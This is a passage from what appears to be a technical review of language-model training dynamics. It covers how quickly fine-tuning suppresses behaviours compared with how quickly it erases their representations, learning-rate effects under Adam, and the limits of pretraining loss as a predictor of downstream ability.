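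Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates and found that lowering the rate slowed the loss of deleted rules' representations more than it slowed the suppression of the rules. Adam's updates are about the size of the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. After t steps, a weight has moved about ηt if its updates all point the same way, and about η√t if they point in random directions. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth should therefore make a weight take ten times as long to move the same distance in the first case, and a hundred times as long in the second. Suppression followed the first pattern, and the loss of representations followed the second.

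They also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens once their logits were far enough below the highest one. Suppression then levelled off, but the representations deteriorated just as fast, so continued suppression was not the cause. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values slowed or prevented this deterioration, while strong weight decay sped it up.

These results fit the theory that gradient noise keeps the weights moving after the loss converges. They don't test whether the noise moves the weights towards flatter solutions, because that drift also takes about 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. The weights' distance from their starting point grew roughly as the square root of time, which suggests that much of the movement was random.

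The two timescales also appeared in a model of ordinary text. Luo and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after step 100. When given French text again, it recovered its French almost immediately if fine-tuning had not yet reached that step, and much more slowly if it had. A version with English and Turkish gave similar results. In two larger models that write code, the researchers saw the separation only in some cases.

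### What each comparison held fixed

The evidence for and against loss as a summary of ability comes from comparisons that kept different things constant:

| Comparison | The same for every model | Different between models |
|---|---|---|
| OPT at equal perplexity | Data, tokeniser, model family | Size, batch size, number of steps |
| 28 bilingual models at equal loss | Data source, tokeniser, architecture, completed learning rate schedule | Size, number of tokens |
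| Wide and deep transformers | 250 billion training tokens | Number and width of layers |
| OLMo-2-1B with different weight decay | Model family, size, tokens per weight | Weight decay |
| OLMo-1B checkpoints before fine-tuning | Architecture, training run | Number of tokens, current learning rate |
| Small models with long pretraining | Data source, size within each comparison, learning rate lowered to zero | Number of tokens |

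Loss can predict scores very well across a wide range of models but fail to predict differences between models with similar losses. Suppose scores rise by 10 points for every 0.1 that the loss falls, and other factors can change a score by 2 points. Among models whose losses differ by 0.5, loss accounts for up to 50 points, far more than the other factors. Among checkpoints whose losses differ by 0.005, it accounts for only half a point, which is less than the 2 points from other factors.

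Averaging over tasks hides some of these other factors. In a set of 74 tasks, a gain of 7.4 points on one task raises the average by only 0.1. Loss is also an average over text like the training data, so it gives little information about inputs that are rare or missing there. Transformers trained on synthetic text can have almost the same loss but different scores on other tasks, and a network can lose its ability to learn in context while its training loss falls. Fine-tuning adds another difference, because two models that predict equally well can respond very differently to the same change in weights.

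No comparison in the table keeps the loss equal while changing only how long the model trained. Liu and colleagues came close when they kept training a transformer on real web pages through a long plateau. A stronger test would repeat that experiment with several pretraining seeds, choose early and late checkpoints with the same validation loss, and give each the same fine-tuning. If the late checkpoints consistently adapted better or worse, their average loss could not explain the difference.
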